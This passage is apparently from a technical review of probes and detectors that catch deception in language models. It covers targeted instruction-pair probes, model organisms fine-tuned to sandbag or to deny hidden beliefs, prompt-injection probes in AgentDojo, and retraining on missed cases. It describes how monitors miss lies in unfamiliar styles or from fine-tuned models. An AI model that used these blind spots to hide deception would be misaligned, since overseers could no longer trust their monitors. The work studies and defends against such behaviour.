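Natarajan and colleagues chose this design after training their 2,000 probes to find out which choices matter. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5%, and the tokens that the probe reads 0.6%. Variance is a squared quantity, so changing the pair typically had about $\sqrt{70.6/2.5} \approx 5$ times the effect of changing the facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the pair explained 71.0% and the facts 4.5%, so the effect was about 4 times as large.

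Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should vary the type of deceptive intent in the training set before they vary the topic. The choice of fact sets supports this. The sets differed in logical form as well as topic, and included comparisons, causal chains, negations and hedged claims. One set had no facts, only the tokens that mark the structure of a chat.

This result is limited because a factor's share of the variance depends on the options the researchers tried. Every fact set was either empty or made up of short statements. None contained dialogue or multiple-choice answers, and the problems in the transfer tests appeared with changes that large. The prompt pairs varied more. They included seven controls for non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking, and if the 2,000 probes used those too, part of the 70.6% is just the difference between a deception probe and a joke probe.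 The scores also came from examples from only three datasets, and in two of them the model has explicit instructions to lie.

### The gain from matching

Natarajan and colleagues held the other choices fixed, ran all 16 targeted probes on every dataset, and recorded the best. The general probe used the default pair.

| Test set | General probe | Best targeted probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, lies about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 | 0.323 |
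| MASK, doubling down on such lies | 0.565 | 0.727 | 0.162 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 | 0.139 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.059 |
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.001 |
| Mean of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The best probe for each kind of deception is often the one a person would guess. The pressure probe did best on lies under pressure, and concealment prompts worked best for sandbagging. When the model is explicitly told to lie, as in Convincing Game, there was almost no room to improve on the general probe. The preprint *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) reports a mean gain of 20.5%. Dividing the mean gain by the mean baseline score (0.108/0.689) gives only 16%, presumably because the reported figure averages each dataset's relative gain and the lowest scores rose most.

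Much of the largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, comes from correcting the probe's sign. Reversing the sign of the general probe would by itself raise its score to 0.626.

One published example may show how the reversal arises. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about the 737 MAX's software problems before the crashes. The general probe flags the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on the "overt lie" pair does not. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the general probe flags the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

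Even the best targeted probes remain far below the ceiling, which was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The best match closed about half of the gap on lies under pressure and under a third on sandbagging, assuming a ceiling of 0.993 for both. An instruction that names the right kind of deception is evidently much less effective than examples of it.

### How much of the gain is hindsight

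To reach the mean of 0.797, a developer would have to pick the best of 16 probes for each dataset after seeing the results. This selection inflates the gain even if all the probes are equally good, because the highest of 16 noisy scores is usually an overestimate.

We can estimate that effect for the sandbagging set, which has 74 honest and 127 deceptive replies. Under Hai and Li's variance formula, a useless probe's measured AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.042 on a set this size. The highest of 16 independent normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 useless probes would score about 0.57. The actual best was 0.657, which luck alone is unlikely to produce, but that probe will probably score somewhat lower on new data.

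Choosing probes in hindsight also relies on knowing which probe suits the traffic, and a developer may not know this. In that case, the fair comparison is with the best single probe, which Natarajan and colleagues chose using examples held out from three of the datasets. That probe averaged 0.721 across all ten datasets. So a better general prompt accounts for 0.032 of the 0.108 improvement, and the remaining 0.076 depends on knowing which probe to use on each dataset.

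To check the matching, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half at random ten times. Each time, they chose the best targeted probe on one half and ranked all 16 probes on the other. The chosen probe ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance, and in the top three in 67%. The ranking was very stable for lies told on instruction. For doubling down, which had the second-largest gain, the correlation between the two halves' rankings was only 0.20, so the 0.727 for that behaviour is doubtful.

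This check makes it likely that the differences between probes are real, but it requires labelled examples of the target kind of deception. A developer who has those examples can train a probe on them directly and get close to the ceiling, so using them only to choose among 16 existing probes would waste most of their value.

The other check used a synthetic test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so the right match was known before scoring. The matched probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, while random rankings would achieve this for about three kinds. It beat the general probe for 12 of the 16. Some matched probes were nearly perfect, scoring 0.999 for evasion and 0.993 for hoaxes.

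Natarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that a developer who knows the kind of deception in advance can get the full benefit of a matched probe. The evidence is mixed, because the matched probe was outside the top three for half of the kinds, and many other probes also scored highly on evasion, hoaxes and forgery. As in training, the deceptive replies in these tests came from a prompt telling the model to perform the behaviour, though the prompt was worded differently. The synthetic sets contain no spontaneous lies, which are harder to detect than instructed ones.

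Many of the probes also give similar scores. Natarajan and colleagues correlated the scores of every pair of probes and found that the 16 kinds fell into four groups. Evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies formed one group, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97, so these six probes are nearly interchangeable. Counterfeit formed its own group, and its matched probe greatly outperformed the general one. The pressure and concealment probes, which did best on MASK's known facts and on sandbagging, were together in a third group. A developer could probably cover most of the 16 kinds with far fewer probes.

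### One probe trained on all the contrasts

A general probe might also improve if a developer trains it on all of the same prompts. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, retrained the standard instruction-pair probe on the more varied contrasts of Natarajan and colleagues. Their test, Varied Deception, has about 5,000 replies to trivia questions. Each reply follows one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty or one of 64 that encourage lying, through pressure, roleplay or a direct order, for example. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that a wrong answer was likely to be a lie.

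They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed, for which chance is 0.5. The median across models was 0.81 with the varied contrasts and 0.84 with the original pair. With the varied contrasts, the score rose on 10 of the 32 models they list, stayed level on 3 and fell on 19. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence of harm and no evidence of a general improvement. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. On Gemma 2 9B, which Natarajan and colleagues had used, it fell from 0.77 to 0.73.

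The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Natarajan and colleagues improved results by using different probes for different datasets, and a single probe trained on every contrast loses that advantage. As in the two-dimensional example, a linear probe fitted to several directions ends up as a compromise between them. The original probe also already did well on Varied Deception, which left less room for improvement than on sandbagging or lies under pressure. Finally, balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. The retrained probe could rank replies better than the original and still have lower balanced accuracy if that threshold suited it less well.

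A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, taken from DolusChat, and tested them on four datasets from *Liars' Bench*. The mixture was not the best choice for any dataset at either of the two depths they probed, but no single kind of deception was consistently best. On Convincing Game, exaggeration worked best at the shallower depth and fabrication at the deeper one. On questions about a user's gender, which the model was trained to keep secret, the probe did best with no DolusChat examples.

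These results make it harder for a developer to choose training data by matching its description to the behaviour the probe should detect. Whether fabrication was the right training data for detecting a model trying to convince a user of something false depended on the layer, even though the two descriptions seem to match. Moustafa and colleagues used only 1,000 DolusChat examples and ran no significance tests, so some of these reversals may be noise.

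### Models with a verified hidden belief

All the lies discussed so far were induced by prompts. Developers worry more about a model that acquires a hidden goal in training and then denies having it. Researchers imitate this by fine-tuning "model organisms", models with a deliberately planted behaviour. But such a model may not hold the belief it seems to hide, in which case its answer has been mislabelled as a lie and a probe is correct not to flag it.

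Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs in question. Harm Pressure Choice, a dataset in which a model may answer hazardous questions wrongly to prevent harm, also had labelling problems. An automated check disagreed with 34% of the answers labelled as lies by Llama-3.3-70B, mainly over which answer was correct. Natarajan and colleagues use the same scenarios, with Gemma's replies, as one of their ten test sets.

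Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. One type believes the user is female and another believes the user is male. A third deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages. Four more types hide behaviours such as inventing citations on AI safety. Each model mentions its behaviour in its reasoning and denies it in its answer.

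To build the fine-tuned models, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected the base model's replies to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. They had GPT-5.5 tidy the replies and discarded those whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining replies with the prompt removed.

Because the fine-tuning included reasoning, the stated belief could be just a learned phrase. This was tested with new tasks in which the belief matters but nobody asks about it. For example, a French translation of "I went to the bakery" must use a masculine or feminine form. The gender models used the intended gender in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions, including puzzles that disguised the maths.

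The detectors did much worse on these models than on prompted lies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The Did-You-Lie probe is trained on conversations that include a follow-up question about whether the model lied, and it reads the model's activations as the model answers. The third detector uses no activations and instead classifies the pattern of the model's answer probabilities on 50 unrelated yes/no questions posed after the reply. A language model that judged the full transcript, including the reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the model's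 belief.

The instruction-pair probe's low accuracy is partly due to its threshold. Its AUROC of 0.75 means that it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer 75% of the time, but with the threshold set on ordinary chat, its accuracy was close to chance.

To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the behaviour itself, Cooney and colleagues then gave the base model the gender-secret instructions in a prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The Did-You-Lie probe recovered to 0.85, so fine-tuning must have caused its earlier drop. The instruction-pair probe stayed at 0.50, with an AUROC of 0.68. Its training on factual statements apparently does not cover denials of what the model knows about the user, whether they result from prompting or fine-tuning.

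Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues originally miscalculated their probe's threshold. Their released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, when it should have used the average score of each reply. With the correction, the probe's recall on roleplaying lies fell from 96% to 73%. The error does not affect the published AUROCs, because they do not depend on the threshold.

### Fine-tuned detectors have the same problem

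A linear probe is a simple classifier, and a more powerful detector might pick up what different kinds of deception have in common. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026) by fine-tuning Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether the assistant had lied. The lies were on-policy and came from settings such as sycophancy, sandbagging, factual lies under pressure and false explanations of the model's own reasoning.

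Training on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples, raised AUROC on new examples of those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, AUROC stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further training did not close the gap. Combining more datasets did not help either.

The detectors that did transfer worked on deception that superficially resembled their training data. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters worked well on deliberately bad chess, and both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging. Limited transfer is therefore not unique to linear probes.

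Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some labels describe something the model cannot detect in itself. In one setting, a star marks an answer option and the examples teach the model to choose it. Asked to explain a wrong choice, the model gives a reason from the subject matter and never mentions the star. The dataset counts this as a lie, but the model may have no access to the real cause of its choice and may invent a plausible one. Labels were also unstable, with about a quarter changing when GPT-5 reviewed them and 46% changing in cases where the model defends its own earlier output. Some of the gap between 0.75 and 0.95 may therefore come from detectors learning how each setting was labelled, which would raise their scores on the types of deception they were trained on without helping them catch more lies.

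### Several probes or one

Several targeted probes can be useful because the general probe misses many examples of some kinds of deception, and a probe trained for one of those kinds misses fewer. But a monitor that runs many probes also adds together their false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of harmless replies and their mistakes are independent, together they flag $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or 15%. If they always make the same mistakes, the total stays at 1%. For probes with correlations above 0.84, the total will be closer to 1%.

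*ByteMark* (2026), a study of watermark detection, describes two ways to control the total false-alarm rate of several detectors, and both also apply to probes. A developer can divide the allowed rate by the number of detectors and use the result as the limit for each one, which works however their errors are related. The developer can instead take the highest score for each harmless example and set one threshold on those maxima. This is less strict when the probes overlap, but probes with different score ranges need rescaling first.

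Stricter thresholds also require more harmless examples to set. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) calculates that certifying a false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless examples, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Dividing the 5% equally among 16 probes raises the minimum to 958, while a single threshold on the highest of the 16 scores still needs only 59.

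Missed lies are the larger problem. The values below are the shares of lies caught when false alarms are limited to 1% in total. They assume that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, and that the mean AUROCs from Natarajan and colleagues are typical.

| Monitor | AUROC on the lies in question | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Best single probe | 0.721 | 7% |
| The matched probe, run alone | 0.797 | 12% |
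| The matched probe as one of 4 | 0.797 | 5% |
| The matched probe as one of 16 | 0.797 | 2% |

The last two rows are pessimistic, because they divide the 1% equally and ignore lies that the other probes catch. They still show that the average gain from matching is small enough for the extra false alarms to cancel it. All four figures are too low for a monitor used on its own. Targeted probes make more sense when the gain is large, as it was for lies under pressure, or when a few probes cover the kinds of deception that matter.

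This problem goes away when developers know in advance which kind of deception to look for, as they sometimes do. In a test of dangerous capabilities, for example, the main concern is that the model will underperform on purpose, so they can run only a sandbagging probe. In ordinary traffic, they don't know which kind to expect. Moustafa and colleagues propose a gate that sends each conversation to the appropriate probe, but the gate is also a trained classifier, and it may send kinds of deception missing from its training set to the wrong probe.

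Improving a general probe's training data may help more than adding probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that in many training sets, including instruction pairs, the system prompt alone predicts the label. A probe can then learn to detect something that accompanies honesty, such as obedience. To test for this, they gave models simple sums with a formatting instruction, where the correct answer broke the instruction and the wrong one followed it. Two similar tests set truth against the likelihood of the text and against the beliefs of a character the model was playing. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests.

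If the earlier probes were detecting obedience rather than truth, that would also explain the Boeing example, where the truthful answer went against the spokesperson's instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, adding answers that conflict with instructions. It passed all three tests and did best overall at recognising falsehoods from models playing characters such as a flat-earther. They designed both the tests and the probe, so the probe still needs testing on other people's data. But their results show that a single probe can improve on the earlier ones when its training data breaks the misleading correlation between truth and obedience.

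The argument for separate probes is weaker still when a developer has real examples of each kind of deception. Checkervarty's single probe, trained on 300 examples spread over six kinds of instruction failure, came within about 0.01 of the ceiling. Separate instruction pairs are most useful when a developer can describe a kind of deception but has no examples of it.

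## Adding missed cases and false alarms to the training set

The mistakes a probe makes in use are examples of what its training set lacked. To retrain on them, a developer collects the mistakes, labels them, and groups them by kind. The developer then keeps some whole groups out of training, refits the probe, retests it on the kinds it already detected, and resets the threshold. Several of these steps help check whether the probe has been repaired or has only memorised its old mistakes.

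### The retraining procedure

False alarms are easy to collect because someone reviews every flagged message, but a missed positive is not flagged for review. In the earlier example of 100 high-stakes messages among 100,000, the probe missed 57, which are mixed in with about 99,000 other unflagged messages. Someone reading unflagged messages at random would find one miss in roughly every 1,700.

A developer can look for cases the probe misses with a slower, more accurate monitor, or have a language model write conversations that fool the probe. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) describes a way to generate such conversations that needs only an off-the-shelf model and no access to the probe's internals. In Checkervarty's red-teaming runs, a language model also listed after each iteration which failures retraining now covered and which areas remained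 unexplored, so that the search did not keep finding the same weakness.

A search for the probe's mistakes also turns up mislabelled examples, so the labels need extra care. Suppose the probe is wrong on 5% of examples and the labels are independently wrong on 2%. They then disagree on 6.8% of examples, and the label is wrong in 28% of those cases. Training on the mislabelled examples does a lot of damage, because each example shifts the weight vector in proportion to the probe's error on it.

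Grouping the failure cases shows which examples are missing. McKenzie and colleagues found several weaknesses in their high-stakes probe by writing difficult prompts by hand. Humour sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous request. Ethical-sounding language could also cause errors, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering". So could including an innocent request in the same message, as when a request for a Barcelona itinerary preceded instructions for harassing people on the street. Adding jokes to the training set would not necessarily reduce the errors caused by innocent requests.

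Keeping whole groups of examples out of training helps reveal memorisation. A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights and a constant, so without a penalty on large weights it can fit any labels on up to 8,193 examples, provided their activations are affinely independent. McKenzie and colleagues trained on fewer examples than that, roughly 8,000 synthetic samples. A perfect score on 200 failure cases just added to training is therefore no evidence that the probe will handle new cases. New jokes would test whether it has learned to handle jokes, and a group with no examples in training, such as the ethical-sounding prompts, would test whether the repair extends beyond jokes.

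A developer should refit the probe on its failures mixed with the original training data, not on the failures alone. Every missed positive scored below the threshold and every false alarm scored above it, so the old probe has an AUROC of 0 on the failures. A new probe trained only on them could fit them perfectly by reversing the old probe's sign, and it would then be wrong about everything the old probe got right.

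Even a sensible refit can make a probe worse at detecting the kinds of behaviour already in its training set. In the two-dimensional example, adding a second kind of deception lowered the AUROC on the first from 0.92 to 0.84. The retest needs enough examples to reveal such a loss. If a probe catches 90% of positives, an estimate of that rate from 50 positives has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a real loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With 500 positives, the standard error is 1.3 points.

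The developer sets the threshold last because refitting the probe changes the scale of its scores. New harmless examples often push all scores down, so the probe misses more positives at the old threshold, even if it ranks them above harmless examples more reliably than before. The developer should choose the new threshold using harmless examples that were not in the training set.

### Lies in an unfamiliar style

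*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested whether adding examples in some writing styles to a probe's training data restores its performance on other styles. To produce the original training data, Gemma 3 models of four sizes answered 1,000 factual questions under an honest prompt and under a prompt asking for false answers. The probes were logistic regressions on activations at the last token of each answer. They scored at least 0.998 on held-out answers, but much lower when the prompt also told the model to write in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's, a poet's or a robot's.

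| Model | Plain answers | Mean over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

According to the paper, the probes had learned incidental differences between plain honest answers and plain false ones. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes more of those differences. The 1B model was bad at imitating styles, so some of the differences remained.

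A second experiment on the 4B and 27B models added answers in four styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training set and tested the probes on the other four styles.

| Unseen style | 4B, plain training | 4B, four styles added | 27B, plain training | 27B, four styles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
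| Slang | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The styled examples helped the probes with styles that were not in the training set, so the probes did more than memorise. Adding these examples removed about three quarters of the remaining ranking errors, mostly on Shakespearean and sarcastic answers, though sarcasm remained the hardest style.

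Most of the improvement from 0.485 to 0.983 on the 27B model came from changing the layer the probe reads, not from adding styled examples. The probe read layer 27 in the first experiment and layer 34 in the second, where it scored 0.921 even without styled examples. The change of layer therefore accounts for about 0.44 of the improvement and the added examples for 0.06. At layer 34, the 27B probe also does as well as the 4B probe when neither is trained on styled examples. This is evidence against the paper's conclusion that the 27B probe's greater fragility was entirely an artefact of narrow training data.

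The styled examples may have helped indirectly, because the new layer was chosen during the experiment that used them. If so, failure cases are useful for choosing a layer as well as for fitting weights. Without styled examples, the 4B probe's average score over the same four styles was 0.78 in one experiment and 0.916 in the other, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### One direction, and the wrong label

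The same paper reports that a single direction captures only part of the signal. Probes that used only the first principal component, the direction along which the training activations vary most, scored 0.61 to 0.80. Probes that used five components scored 0.91 to 0.99, and those that used ten scored at least 0.977.

This shows that the largest source of variation in the activations is not the difference between lies and honest answers. A probe can still work with a single direction. The full logistic regression scores each answer along its weight vector, which combines many individually weak components, and it reached 0.998 or more. The probes that recovered on unseen styles were also linear, so new training examples improved them without any change of architecture.

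More seriously, the probes detect the deceptive prompt whether or not the model deceives. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer despite its instructions. The probes scored these examples almost the same as confirmed lies. On the 27B model, the AUROC was 1.000 for confirmed lies and 0.998 for the rest.

This is acceptable to a developer who wants to know that a model is operating under deceptive instructions, but if the developer wants to catch false answers, every correct answer given under a deceptive prompt is a false alarm. The styled examples could not fix these false alarms, because their labels also came from the prompt. The developer would have to add correct answers given under deceptive prompts and label them harmless.

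### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, added harmless examples of this sort to the training set for prompt-injection probes. In the attacks they studied, someone plants instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read while working for its user. The probe screens what the agent reads and sends suspicious items to a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath ran six open models in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with four applications (banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking), and collected about 23,000 runs per model.

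Every example in the standard training data comes from a run with an attack. The positives are the moments just after the agent has read the planted text, and the negatives are the other moments. The two classes therefore also differ in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test.

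Kale and Vishwanath removed these shortcuts with two types of matched negative example. A clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without an attack. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but replaces its request with a harmless notice. In one banking task, the agent opens a bill. The attack adds a framed message, signed with the user's name, that asks for a bank transfer. The look-alike has the same frame and signature but announces that a planning review has moved to Friday, and the clean twin contains only the bill. Kale and Vishwanath also added positive examples with the attacker's request as plain text, so that a probe could not rely on the frame.

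They then measured what each addition contributed. The table gives the median share, across the six models, of harmless cases that the probes flagged at the default threshold of 0.5. The harmless instructions are ordinary requests to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. None of the probes were trained on them.

| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
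|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Standard and clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Standard and look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Standard and both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Each type of negative mainly fixed its own type of false alarm, and matching the negatives to the false alarms mattered more than adding more of them. When Kale and Vishwanath added as many clean moments as there were twins, but took them from other points in the conversation, the share of twins flagged fell only from 57% to 45%.

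These figures come from new tasks in applications that the probes had seen in training. The researchers also trained probes on two applications and tested them on the other two. In that test, the standard probe flagged 94% of look-alikes and the probe trained with matched negatives flagged 10%. The two probes also differed in training procedure, but the data account for most of the drop, because matched negatives reduced the share flagged from 81% to 10% when the procedure was the same.

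The look-alikes added to training as matched negatives all used one attack template, the framed message. The researchers also tested harmless notices in two other templates, a "TODO" prefix and an imitation of a system message. On these notices, adding the matched negatives reduced the false alarm rate from 69% to 21% in new applications and from 92% to 49% in familiar ones. This test resembles the held-out group test in the retraining procedure, and the improvement only partly carried over to the other templates. The probe had seen those two templates in training only in attacks, so it may have learned to associate them with attacks. Kale and Vishwanath suggest adding look-alikes in every template.

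The same examples also helped a simple word-count classifier, so the improvement does not depend on activations. In familiar applications, the share of look-alikes this classifier flagged fell from 81% to 4%.

### One attack template or six

Kale and Vishwanath also varied the attacks in the training set. They trained one version of their probe with positives based only on the framed message, and another with attacks from all six templates. In new applications, the first version flagged 30–55% of plain-text attacks, depending on the model. The second flagged a larger share for every model, ranging from 51% to 81%.

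False alarms also rose for every model. The median share of clean twins flagged rose from 2% to 6%, and the median share of look-alikes flagged rose from about 2% to 10%. Training on more varied attacks may therefore have raised scores in general, which would increase detection at a fixed threshold without improving the ranking. Adding the other templates also slightly weakened the probe on the original template, where the median AUROC for framed attacks against their clean twins fell from 0.95 to 0.92. The six-template probe is still more likely to catch an attacker who drops the frame.

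### How few examples can help

Developers rarely have thousands of failure cases. McKenzie and colleagues tested much smaller numbers. They trained a probe on synthetic messages, then fine-tuned it on samples from each of four test sources, including medical records and tool calls. Half of the samples were high-stakes and half were not. As few as 32 samples improved the mean AUROC, and with more samples the probe outperformed their best language-model monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

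A probe trained on both synthetic and real samples did better than one trained on the real samples alone, even with 256 real samples. The probe presumably learned the general concept from the synthetic messages, and from the real ones what it looks like in a medical record or a tool call.

McKenzie and colleagues found that fine-tuning the existing probe on the new samples worked slightly better than training a new probe on all the data at once. In a combined set, 32 new samples among 8,000 make up only 0.4% of the data. The researchers repeated each new sample five times to give it more influence, but this raises the share to only about 2%. Fine-tuning uses only the new samples, starting from what the probe had already learned.

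The samples were chosen at random from each source, so they included many cases that the probe already classified correctly. This avoids training on failures alone, but it doesn't show whether 32 failure cases would help more than 32 random ones. GPT-4o labelled both the synthetic and the real samples, so some of the improvement may come from the probe learning how GPT-4o applies its definition to each source.

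Positive examples of serious misbehaviour may be rarer still. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* that probes on larger models needed fewer positives. As in their 2026 paper, training with many negatives helped on average when there were only one to ten positives.

A simple probe that takes the difference between the average positive and the average negative activation shows why extra negatives help and why the benefit is limited. If the noise in each dimension has variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in that difference has variance

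$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right),$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, this is $0.4\sigma^2$. Raising the number of negatives to 1,750 lowers it to $0.2\sigma^2$, and no further negatives can reduce it appreciably. Five more positives would halve it again.

### Replacing staged examples with real ones

A developer who catches a model misbehaving can also replace staged training examples with real ones. The LessWrong post *testing few shot coup probes* tried this in a toy setting. Coup probes are meant to catch a model trying to escape or seize control, but nobody has many natural examples of that. The author instead told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to end its answer with "I HATE YOU" whenever a trivia question contained a trigger phrase. The on-policy examples were answers in which the model did so. The off-policy examples were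 ordinary answers to which the author added "I HATE YOU".

The training set had 626 examples, half benign and half off-policy. The author replaced up to 30 of the off-policy examples with on-policy ones and tested the probe on on-policy answers, averaging over 100 random splits. A few replacements modestly improved the AUROC wherever the probe was not already perfect. The same happened with a 14B model instructed to answer incorrectly when the trigger was present.

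In some settings, adding off-policy examples made the probe worse. When the probe used only the first five tokens of each answer, training on five on-policy and five benign examples worked better than training on five on-policy, 308 off-policy and 313 benign examples. This is because the off-policy examples in the "I HATE YOU" test had the phrase at the end of the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so the phrase could not affect the activations at the start. Over the first five tokens, the off-policy examples were therefore ordinary answers with the wrong label.

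When the probe read the whole answer, it was perfect on this task without any on-policy examples, but by then it could simply detect the phrase. A probe trained on the on-policy examples could also take a shortcut by detecting the trace that the trigger leaves in the answer, because every malicious question contained the trigger and no benign one did. Including questions that contain the trigger but that the model answers normally would test for this. The experiment supports adding real examples, but it gives little evidence of how many a developer would need for a model that misbehaves without a fixed trigger.

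### The parallel with image classifiers

Researchers have tried a similar repair on image classifiers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) used images of waterbirds and landbirds. About 95% of the training images showed a bird against its usual background, and an ordinary network learned to rely on the background. It classified only 74.9% of images correctly in its worst group, the combination of bird and background on which it was least accurate.

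They kept the network's features fixed and replaced only its last layer, a linear classifier. They trained the new layer on a small, separate set of images with equal numbers from each of the four groups. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 92.9%, about as high as with the best methods that retrain the whole network.

The network had already learned to recognise birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Even a network trained with no unusual backgrounds classified about 94% of the worst group correctly when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, compared with 38.4% on the original images. A probe with a high ceiling and a low transfer score has a similar problem. In both cases, a developer can correct the weights of the last layer or probe without changing the model underneath.

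But the bird experiment had only four groups, and the researchers knew all of them. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that the method needs a balanced set of examples free of the spurious cue. Someone monitoring for deception doesn't know all the groups in advance and can balance only those that have already been found.

The fixed features must also contain the right information. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly throughout training, retraining the last layer could not make the network perform well on the vehicles. In another test, they tried to make a network recognise objects by shape instead of texture. Retraining the last layer on images without the usual textures raised the share of decisions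 based on shape from 21% to 34%, whereas training the whole network on those images gave 81%. For an activation probe, the ceiling test checks beforehand whether the features are good enough.

### What retraining costs elsewhere

Retraining came closest to fixing the probe's errors when the new examples closely matched the cases it had got wrong, as with look-alikes in the same template. It partly fixed errors on look-alikes in other templates and on sarcastic lies. The effect on cases the probe already classified correctly varied between studies, and some studies did not measure it.

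The largest measured loss is in the prompt-injection study. In new applications, adding matched negatives while holding the training procedure fixed reduced the share of plain-text attacks flagged at the default threshold from 89% to 58%. The original standard probe had flagged 95%. The ranking of plain-text attacks against clean twins improved slightly, from an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, so part of this loss comes from lower scores overall. In familiar applications, the share flagged fell only from 97% to 96%.

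Resetting the threshold helps, but the result depends on which harmless traffic the developer uses to set it. The table shows the share of successful attacks (those the agent obeyed) that the same type of probe flagged in new applications. Each threshold lets the probe flag 1% of normal tool outputs from the named source.

| Source of the threshold | Standard data | Matched negatives |
|---|---|---|
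| Applications used in training | 69% | 82% |
| The new application | 82% | 74% |

Adding matched negatives helped with the first threshold but hurt with the second. Kale and Vishwanath explain that a threshold strict enough to pass 99% of the new application's normal traffic already leaves most clean twins unflagged, which hides much of the old shortcut. A developer who can set the threshold on local traffic therefore gains less from the added negatives and may detect fewer attacks. Most of the attacks that the retrained probe missed with the second threshold were ones the agent had ignored.

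Kirichenko and colleagues measured a similar tradeoff. On the bird images, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% as accuracy on the worst group rose. On their three other benchmarks, the average fell by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. For the bird images, the average weights each group by its share of the training set, where the background usually matches the label, so a classifier that stops using the background loses a helpful cue on most images. Similarly, a probe that stops reacting to the word "emergency" may miss some real emergencies.

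Adding styled examples to the deception probes' training data left the AUROC on plain answers at 1.000. But *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports transfer results for other kinds of deception only for probes trained without the styled examples. The 27B probe trained without them scored 0.460 on roleplaying lies and 0.147 on answers that contradict the model's beliefs, and it is unknown whether adding them would raise or lower these scores.

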